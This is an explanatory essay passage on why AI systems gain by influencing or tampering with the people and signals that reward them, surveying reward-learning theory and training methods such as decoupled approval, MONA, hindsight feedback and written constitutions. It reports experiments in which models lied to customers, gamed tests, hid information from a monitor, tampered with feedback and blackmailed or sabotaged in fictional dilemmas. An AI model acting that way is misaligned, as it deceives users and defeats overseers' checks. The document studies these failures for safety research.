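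One solution is to base the reward on what the agent believes about the world instead of on what the camera shows. An agent that models its surroundings well will still know where the real diamond is, because it knows which pictures it attached. A booking assistant rewarded according to its belief about whether a flight exists wouldn't gain by lying to the customer. But the reward function has to measure that belief correctly, and it can't safely rely on the model's written reasoning, since the trained chatbots justified harmful advice in their private scratchpads. If the agent updates the model that produces its beliefs, the same belief may also take a different form, which the reward function would measure incorrectly.

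### Learning that the learner can rig

A system that learns its objective while pursuing it may be able to steer what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks one parent for career advice and adopts whatever goal that parent recommends. The child can earn a reward of 10 if the goal is to be a banker, but only 1 if it is to be a doctor.

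If the child knows that the mother will recommend banking and the father medicine, choosing whom to ask amounts to choosing a goal. The child asks the mother and scores 10. Armstrong and colleagues call this learning process "riggable". Suppose asking the mother subtracts 1 point from the score, whichever goal the child ends up with. The child still asks her, since that yields 9 and asking the father yields only 1. Yet asking her is worse by both standards, because it lowers the banker's score from 10 to 9 and the doctor's from 1 to 0.

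Now suppose the parents always agree, and the child doesn't know which career they favor. Asking either of them reveals a fact that was already settled. This process is "uninfluenceable". Formally, if $h$ is everything the child has done and seen, and $\mu$ is a possible state of the world, then

$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h).$$

The world determines how likely each reward function $R$ is to be correct, and the child's experience is only evidence about which world this is.

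Between these two cases is a process that the child can influence but can't rig. Suppose each parent is equally likely to recommend either career, independently of the other. Whomever the child asks, the chance of hearing "banker" is one half, so the expected reward function is the same. Armstrong and colleagues call any process with this property "unriggable". But when the parents disagree, the child's choice of whom to ask still determines the answer. (Everitt and colleagues, in the paper on reward tampering, use "uninfluenceable" for this weaker property as well.)

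The weaker property can still allow serious manipulation. In one example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent earns a point if its side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to reverse the reward, so that it earns the point if the other side wins. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. The agent reverses the reward anyway, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

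Armstrong and colleagues trained agents in a grid with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south, the father one square away and the mother two squares away. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1. The counterfactual learner used the goal it would have learned by going to the mother, whose answer the researchers assumed was correct.

| What the agent expects | What the ordinary learner does | Score it expects | Its score by the mother's answer | Counterfactual learner's score |
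|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Parents agree, either answer equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the ordinary learner knows what the mother will say but walks over to ask her anyway, because its reward function changes only when it hears her answer. In the second row, it avoids asking for the same reason. Until it asks, it averages the two goals, so the money counts as 5 points. A company that suspected its users would ask for shorter sessions would have a similar reason not to survey them.

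The counterfactual method can make any learning process uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent that has to maximize a reward function written on a piece of paper in an envelope. If someone wrote the function an hour ago, the agent can't influence it, but if someone will write it in an hour, the agent can write its own instead. The counterfactual method has the agent maximize what that person would have written if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent then gains nothing by forging the message, because a forgery contains no information about what the person would have written.

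Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a learning process people can modify while the system is running will almost certainly be riggable. The designer therefore has to get much of it right in advance, including what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues suggest combining uninfluenceable learning with the change-blind design. The agent would learn its target from evidence but ignore the possibility of its learning process being replaced, so it would have no reason to resist the designer correcting a mistake.

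### Leaving a person out of the plan

In Farquhar, Carey and Everitt's *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person standing beside a river is blocking the short path. Pushing the person into the river earns nothing in itself but clears the way, so an ordinary agent does it and collects 10 points.

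A path-specific objective removes the benefit of the push from the agent's calculation. If $a$ is the agent's action, $\bar a$ a default action such as leaving the person alone, and $Z$ the person's position, then the agent maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}[U(a,Z_{\bar a})]\quad\text{instead of}\quad\mathbb{E}[U(a,Z_a)].$$

The agent calculates its reward $U$ as if the person were wherever the default action would have left them. In that calculation, the short way is still blocked after a push, so going that way earns 0 and the agent takes the long way.

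If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, the agent takes their new position as given and uses the short way. In a test where the agent was made to act at random 10% of the time, it averaged 1.43 points because it took advantage of its own accidental pushes. On a corrected score that subtracted 11 points for each push, it averaged 0.9, compared with −1 for the ordinary agent. The objective also gives the agent no reason to help the person out of the water, which we might want it to do.

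A simple penalty for influence would also have worked here. Farquhar and colleagues designed their method for parts of the world they call "delicate", which are easy to exploit and hard to score, such as a user's political beliefs. The designer doesn't have to decide which beliefs are good, but she must estimate what the user's beliefs would have been without the system's influence. She can simulate a trusted default policy, use a rule for how beliefs usually drift, or hold them at their present values. This resembles the choice between the natural-shift and initial-reward objectives, neither of which is neutral.

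Over more than one step, she can't generally measure these effects by experiment, because she would need to see how someone responds to a series of posts while holding the opinions they would have had without seeing them. A simulator can estimate this, but the estimate is only as accurate as the simulator. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* describes the general strategy as hiding an incentive from the system by giving it an inaccurate causal model, in which its outputs don't affect certain parts of the user's state.

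### Influence that remains as a side effect

Farquhar and colleagues also tested their method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, treating readers' interests as delicate. Their recommenders changed those interests more slowly than ordinary recommenders did and predicted clicks about as well. But the interests still drifted, because readers became more interested in whatever they saw. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

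Their method therefore also requires people to be "stable", meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to harm them. They suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable, since people already resist pressure from many directions. That may be too optimistic, given the experiment in which X's feed changed users' opinions in seven weeks.

In *Counterfactual control incentives*, Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman examine the recommender rewarded for clicks predicted from users' original opinions. What earns it reward may be closely correlated with what changes people. For example, the posts that best match a user's present views might also be the ones that radicalize her. The recommender would then radicalize her as reliably as if it were trying to, even though her later opinions have no effect on its reward.

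Derek's assistant, which makes him a poet under the initial-reward objective, is another example. Carroll and colleagues count this as an incentive to influence him, since every best policy changes his evaluation. By the path rule, the assistant has no such incentive, because his new evaluation adds nothing to its reward. Carroll and colleagues' definition is more useful for predicting what will happen to Derek, and the path rule is more useful for finding out why.

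Ties between policies are another problem. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) describes a recommender whose user will watch both videos that match her taste and addictive ones. Showing either kind keeps her watching, so both policies are optimal and the recommender might choose the addictive videos. A designer who wants it to match her taste has to break the tie, as Hudson does with a small bonus for accepting updates.

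### The price of treating people as evidence

The direct learner seeks out the user because information about the target is valuable to it. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues point out that this could lead it to interrogate the user forcefully. Suppose that Daniel's assistant expects to do 5 points' worth of good by acting on its best guess about what he wants, and 8 if it knows for certain. It then gains by questioning him as long as it expects the questions to do less than 3 points' worth of harm. If he hates being questioned and the assistant knows this, it will count his annoyance as harm, but it may not yet know how much he hates it.

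The direct learner also depends on its model of how people produce evidence. The designer has to supply that model, because the learner never observes the intended reward function and so can't check the model against it. The usual noisy-choice rule describes someone pursuing her own aims and doesn't cover someone the system has misled.

In an invented example, Alice's assistant thinks she is equally likely to be better off relaxing her diet or keeping to it. If relaxing is better, helping her relax is worth 10. If keeping to the diet is better, helping her do that is worth only 4, because it is harder to do well. Helping with the wrong one is worth nothing. If the assistant asks her neutrally, she gives the right answer 90% of the time. If it soothes her worries first, she says "relax" 90% of the time, whichever option is better.

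| | Ask neutrally | Soothe first |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant that knows soothing makes her answer worthless | 6.3 | 5.0 |
| Assistant that treats both answers as equally good evidence | 6.3 | 8.5 |

After a neutral question, the assistant is 90% sure of whichever answer Alice gives. Hearing "relax" is then worth 9 and hearing "diet" is worth 3.6. The two answers are equally likely, so asking neutrally is worth 6.3 on average. If the assistant knows that soothing Alice makes her answer uninformative, it expects only 5 from soothing her, because it would have to guess what is good for her, so it asks neutrally. The other assistant expects Alice to say "relax" 90% of the time if it soothes her, and it would take her answer at face value. It therefore values soothing at 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 3.6, or about 8.5. Both assistants treat Alice's answer as evidence of what is good for her, but only the second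 expects to gain by manipulating it.

The counterfactual design avoids some of this. If people respond the same way in the real world and under the safe policy, the agent can learn from data how they make corrections, and the designer doesn't have to specify how far to trust each remark. But the agent may ignore a valid correction that nobody would have made under the safe policy. For example, if the assistant finds a medical study that changes Alice's mind about her diet, it may ignore her new view because she wouldn't have read the study had she never met the assistant. Both designs can also require a lot of computation.

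### Two separate questions

Whether an AI system gains by influencing people depends on whether its actions can change the standard its objective refers to, or the evidence it uses to judge that standard. This is independent of whether preferences are value or evidence of value, which is a question about what the system should serve.

| | The system can gain by changing the standard or the evidence | It can't |
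|---|---|---|
| Preferences are the goal | Maximize Alice's satisfaction at the end of the year | Maximize what she preferred in January, from a sealed record |
| Preferences are evidence | Learn from her approval, however the assistant obtained it | Learn from her approval, discounting any that the assistant produced |

The sealed record passes the test even if Alice was badly wrong in January or has since changed her mind for good reasons. In either case, the assistant's objective would be flawed, and a diagram of its incentives wouldn't show the flaw.

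A designer who takes the evidential view also can't assume that a perfect model of Alice would be enough. In the diagram for direct learning, no arrow runs from the agent's actions to the intended reward function, so the agent can't change what the user wants. But what is good for Alice may depend on what she is like. If her welfare consists of happiness, an assistant could understand it perfectly and still gain by giving her tastes that are easier to please, as the pill does in the Brand-New Life. To prevent that, the designer has to decide which changes in Alice may count in the assistant's favor and make sure that no others do.

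## Training so that influencing the feedback-giver does not pay

A designer who can't say which changes in Alice should count in an assistant's favor can still use several training methods that need no formal model of Alice's values. These methods change which action people judge, how far ahead the system looks, when people judge its actions, or what text it learns from.

### Asking about an action the system didn't take

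*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) considers an assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied she is. Ordinary training treats the rating she gives after an action as a rating of that action, so if the action inflates her ratings, the assistant learns to repeat it.

Decoupled approval breaks this link. At each step, the assistant draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out one and asks the supervisor about the other, and training uses only that answer. The supervisor judges how desirable the action would be overall, including its later consequences, so the assistant has to look only one step ahead.

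Suppose flattering Alice deserves a 4 and helping her deserves a 6, but every score she gives just after being flattered is 5 points too high. In ordinary training, flattery scores 9 and beats help, which scores 6. Under decoupled approval, if the assistant flatters her half the time, the flattery inflates half of her scores, whichever action she is scoring. Help then averages 8.5 and flattery 6.5, so help keeps its 2-point lead and becomes more common.

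In general, let $\delta(s,k)$ be the supervisor's true approval of action $k$ in situation $s$, and $c_{s'}$ the distortion in the situation $s'$ that the assistant's real action leads to. The training algorithm receives

$$\delta(s,k)+c_{s'}.$$

Because the assistant chose $k$ independently of its real action, the distortion is the same on average for every $k$ and cancels out when the algorithm compares them. Uesato and colleagues prove that the average training update is therefore the same as it would be without the distortion.

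They tested this in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. Small apples are worth 1, and a large one behind a locked door is worth 10. The distance between two blocks on the floor encodes the agent's feedback, so the agent can change its feedback by pushing a block. The table covers two standard learning methods, Q-learning and policy gradients. Policy gradient methods directly raise the probability of actions that earn good feedback.

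| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
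| True rewards that the blocks can't affect | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row gained nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6% rate was probably accidental. Decoupled approval with policy gradients matched that rate but earned 7% less.

The penalty failed. Its detector had caught every case of tampering by an agent that hadn't trained against it, but an agent that did train against it learned to move the blocks a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered undetected.

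Much of the improvement came from having agents look only one step ahead. Agents that received approval for the action they took still moved a block when they passed one on the way to an apple, but they didn't seek blocks out. Decoupling removed most or all of the remaining tampering above the accidental rate.

The supervisor in this experiment was unusually good because its approval came from a network that had already learned the task from the true rewards. A human supervisor would have to work out the long-run effects of actions that nobody had taken. The researchers also trained each agent only twice.

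The proof assumes that the distortion doesn't depend on the question, but Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic distortions do. Suppose flattery gives Alice a taste for flattery, adding 5 points to her scores for flattery and nothing to her scores for help. If the assistant flatters her a fraction $p$ of the time, flattery's average score is $4+5p$. Once $p$ passes 40%, flattery scores higher than help, and training makes it even more common. Conspiracy videos would raise Bob's ratings of conspiracy videos in the same way. With a chatbot, Alice also has to read a reply to judge it, so a persuasive reply can influence her rating even if the assistant only asks her about it.

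### Looking one step ahead with an overseer's forecast

*MONA* describes a method with the full name "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An overseer, which may be a person or a program, forecasts how much each action will help with the rest of the task. Training then chooses the action that maximizes

$$r^I(s,a)+r^A(s,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's forecast. Rewards from later steps don't count toward the current one. The system can still learn to prepare for later steps, but only in ways whose use the overseer can see.

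In one experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The first step earned reward for correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem, and the second for code that passed. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that all had the same correct answer, which made them trivial to pass. It earned more measured reward than the model trained with MONA but did worse on a separate set of good tests. Both methods rewarded each step in the same way, but ordinary training also credited the first step with the reward from the second.

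In a second experiment, the model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the rewritten text.

The model with ordinary training learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described an English teacher's finances more negatively than a Welsh teacher's identical finances, and the monitor almost never objected. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, this model's decisions got much worse, while the MONA model's hardly changed. The MONA model did about as well as it could without using nationality. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them,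 and the model still hid the information, so the penalty probably didn't cause the hiding.

The third experiment used a grid world in which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. By blocking the camera with one box, it could push both in and collect the reward twice. A one-step agent didn't learn this trick, but agents with longer horizons did. When the researchers made the overseer's forecasts less accurate, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task well. Some horizons were still long enough for the agent to do the task well but too short for it to learn the trick.

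The method's main drawback is that the system won't learn good plans that the overseer can't recognize as good. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that top players took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. A system trained with MONA would probably not have learned that move. The paper therefore advised against using the method on the systems of early 2025, which it described as having limited potential for harm, and presented the method as preparation for much more capable systems.

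MONA also doesn't help when a single step is enough to cheat. The programming model could write code that recognizes each test and prints the expected answer, and a chatbot can flatter someone in one reply. Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to mislead users within one or two exchanges, so MONA would probably have prevented little of that. The system also still gets more reward if it makes the overseer too optimistic about its current action.

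For Bob, it matters who the overseer is. MONA training removes a recommender's incentive to show him conspiracy videos now to get better ratings next month. But if Bob is the overseer and already believes in the conspiracies, he approves each new video immediately. The designer would do better to choose an overseer whom the recommender doesn't influence.

### Asking people once they know the consequences

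*RLHS* (2025) addresses cases where a single reply misleads the person rating it. Before evaluators rate a piece of advice, they see a simulation of what would happen to someone who followed it, and the developer trains the model on their ratings. In simulations of three advisory tasks and in experiments with people, this method produced more useful advice than training on immediate feedback, and users remained highly satisfied. There was some evidence that the improvement carried over from one task to another.

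The booking assistant that lied about failed bookings shows why this can work. If customers rate the assistant only after learning whether their flight was booked, it gains nothing by lying.

Feedback given in hindsight works less well if the assistant changes what people want. Williams and colleagues' booking assistant learned to talk customers out of traveling when an AI judge was used to filter out its false claims. A customer who no longer wants to see New York may later be completely satisfied with having stayed home. Developers who wait for real consequences before collecting feedback get it after the assistant has already influenced the person giving it.

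Simulated consequences have an advantage here, because the evaluator hasn't lived through the change. A simulation could show Bob, while he still holds his original views, that three months of these videos will make him a contented conspiracy theorist. His rating would then be closer to an informed preference. But the simulation has to include the change, because if Bob sees only that he will be satisfied with his feed, he may approve.

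The assistant may also learn to exploit the simulation. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers replaced the overseer's forecast with the actual result of letting a frozen model finish the task. The model in training again learned to hide nationality in its tone, because the frozen model responded to tone. *MONA* presents this as a failure of hindsight feedback in general, and recommends using forecasts that don't depend on outcomes and dealing with flattery by other methods. *RLHS* also acknowledges that a simple simulation may miss the effects of long, complicated chains of events. Simulated hindsight is therefore most convincing when the consequences are close and easy to describe, as with a flight.

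### Writing down what the system should do

Developers can also rely less on approval by writing a description of good behavior and training a model to follow it. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* sets out the values and behavior the company intends for its models. Anthropic calls the document the final authority on its vision for Claude and wants all other training to be consistent with it, but acknowledges that Claude's behavior may fall short. OpenAI first published its counterpart, the Model Spec, in 2024.

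The constitution distinguishes what users want now from what is good for them. *Anthropic revises Claude's 'Constitution,' and hints at chatbot consciousness* quotes a passage in which Anthropic asks Claude to weigh "the long-term flourishing of the user" as well as the user's more immediate interests. In its summary, Anthropic describes helpfulness as benefiting the people Claude works with. By that standard, a reply that keeps Alice chatting for another hour helps her only if the hour does her some good.

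OpenAI has added principles for teenagers to the Model Spec, some of which address reliance. According to *OpenAI outlines how it wants ChatGPT to talk to teens*, ChatGPT should put teenagers' safety first even when this conflicts with other goals, and should encourage offline relationships and trusted sources of help. Users might rate a model more highly for doing the opposite. In Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, friendly models increased people's interest in AI companionship without measurably improving their health.

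Both documents fit the evidential view better than the satisfaction view, since both distinguish what a user asks for from what benefits her. They don't settle how to weigh the two. A model told to consider Alice's flourishing as well as her immediate wishes still has to decide whether to order the fast food, and it may rely on an idea of flourishing that she doesn't share. But people can at least read the instructions and object to them, which they can't do with the numbers inside a reward model. Allowing such objections is one of the reasons OpenAI gives for making its expectations public.

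Written principles can also change what a model learns from the same examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a set of principles before the usual alignment training. Two models given the same alignment training could then end up with different values, depending on which principles their documents described. Examples of good replies fit many explanations of what makes them good, and the documents seem to affect which one the model learns.

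### Whether the principles carry over

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such training works in situations it didn't cover, using fictional dilemmas in which Claude models could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved, on average across the three, after different kinds of extra training. The amounts are in tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

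| Extra training | Amount | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also explains its values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on good behavior alone helped surprisingly little. To get the better examples, the researchers told the model to think about ethics while writing them, then removed that instruction before training. They also tried selecting examples with the reward model that Anthropic used in training from human feedback, but this worked even worse than the version that left misbehavior at 15%. They believe the reward model's scores poorly reflected how an AI should act in such situations.

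Training on advice is the most interesting case because it looked so unlike the test. In the training conversations, the user, not Claude, was tempted to break a rule, and Claude only gave advice. Claude also rewrote each reply to fit the relevant part of the constitution, and without that step misbehavior was 19%. On a broader automated audit, the model trained on advice did better than the models trained on near-copies of the test.

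In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution, together with stories of AIs behaving well, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. The benefit of training on constitution documents also survived later reinforcement learning. But that stage used tasks meant to make the model harmless, so the result doesn't show that the principles would survive training that rewards flattery. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat where training encourages it, and their main tests measured blackmail and sabotage, which are quite different from misleading a user to get a thumbs-up.

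A later assessment from the same company, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), is less favorable. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. He also reports that Claude and other AIs have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

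The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found that one carefully written set of examples generalized well and a more obvious set didn't, while Lindsey describes how such training usually turns out. He gives a brief judgment in a research plan, without a controlled comparison, but he made it seven months later and was considering newer models. Kutasov and colleagues experimented mainly on older and smaller models, and they say their methods might become less effective as models improve. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that a model trained on a principle about users' long-term interests will follow it with every kind of user. Lindsey adds that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes lapses harder to notice.

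### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it needs | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled approval | A supervisor who can judge actions that nobody has taken | The gain from distorting all feedback equally | Influence that makes people favor particular actions |
| MONA | Forecasts that don't depend on what happened afterwards | The gain from setting up later rewards | Flattery and other one-step tricks, including fooling the overseer |
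| Hindsight feedback | Real consequences, or an accurate simulation of them | The gain from claims that soon prove false | Changes that people come to approve of, and tricks that exploit the simulation |
| Written principles | A clear text, and examples that explain the reasons for good behavior | Some bad behavior, including in situations that training didn't cover | Any reward for influence in the rest of training |

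A developer can combine some of these methods. For a long task, such as planning Daniel's move abroad, she could train the assistant on an overseer's forecasts at each step, so that it gains nothing by setting up later approval. For single pieces of advice, she could show evaluators the simulated consequences, provided she also checks some simulations against what happened to real people. She can give both the overseer and the evaluators written principles on what to look for, such as whether Daniel still has a way to leave the job. If she also trains the assistant on Daniel's thumbs-up ratings, she brings back the reward for pleasing him that the other methods were meant to avoid.
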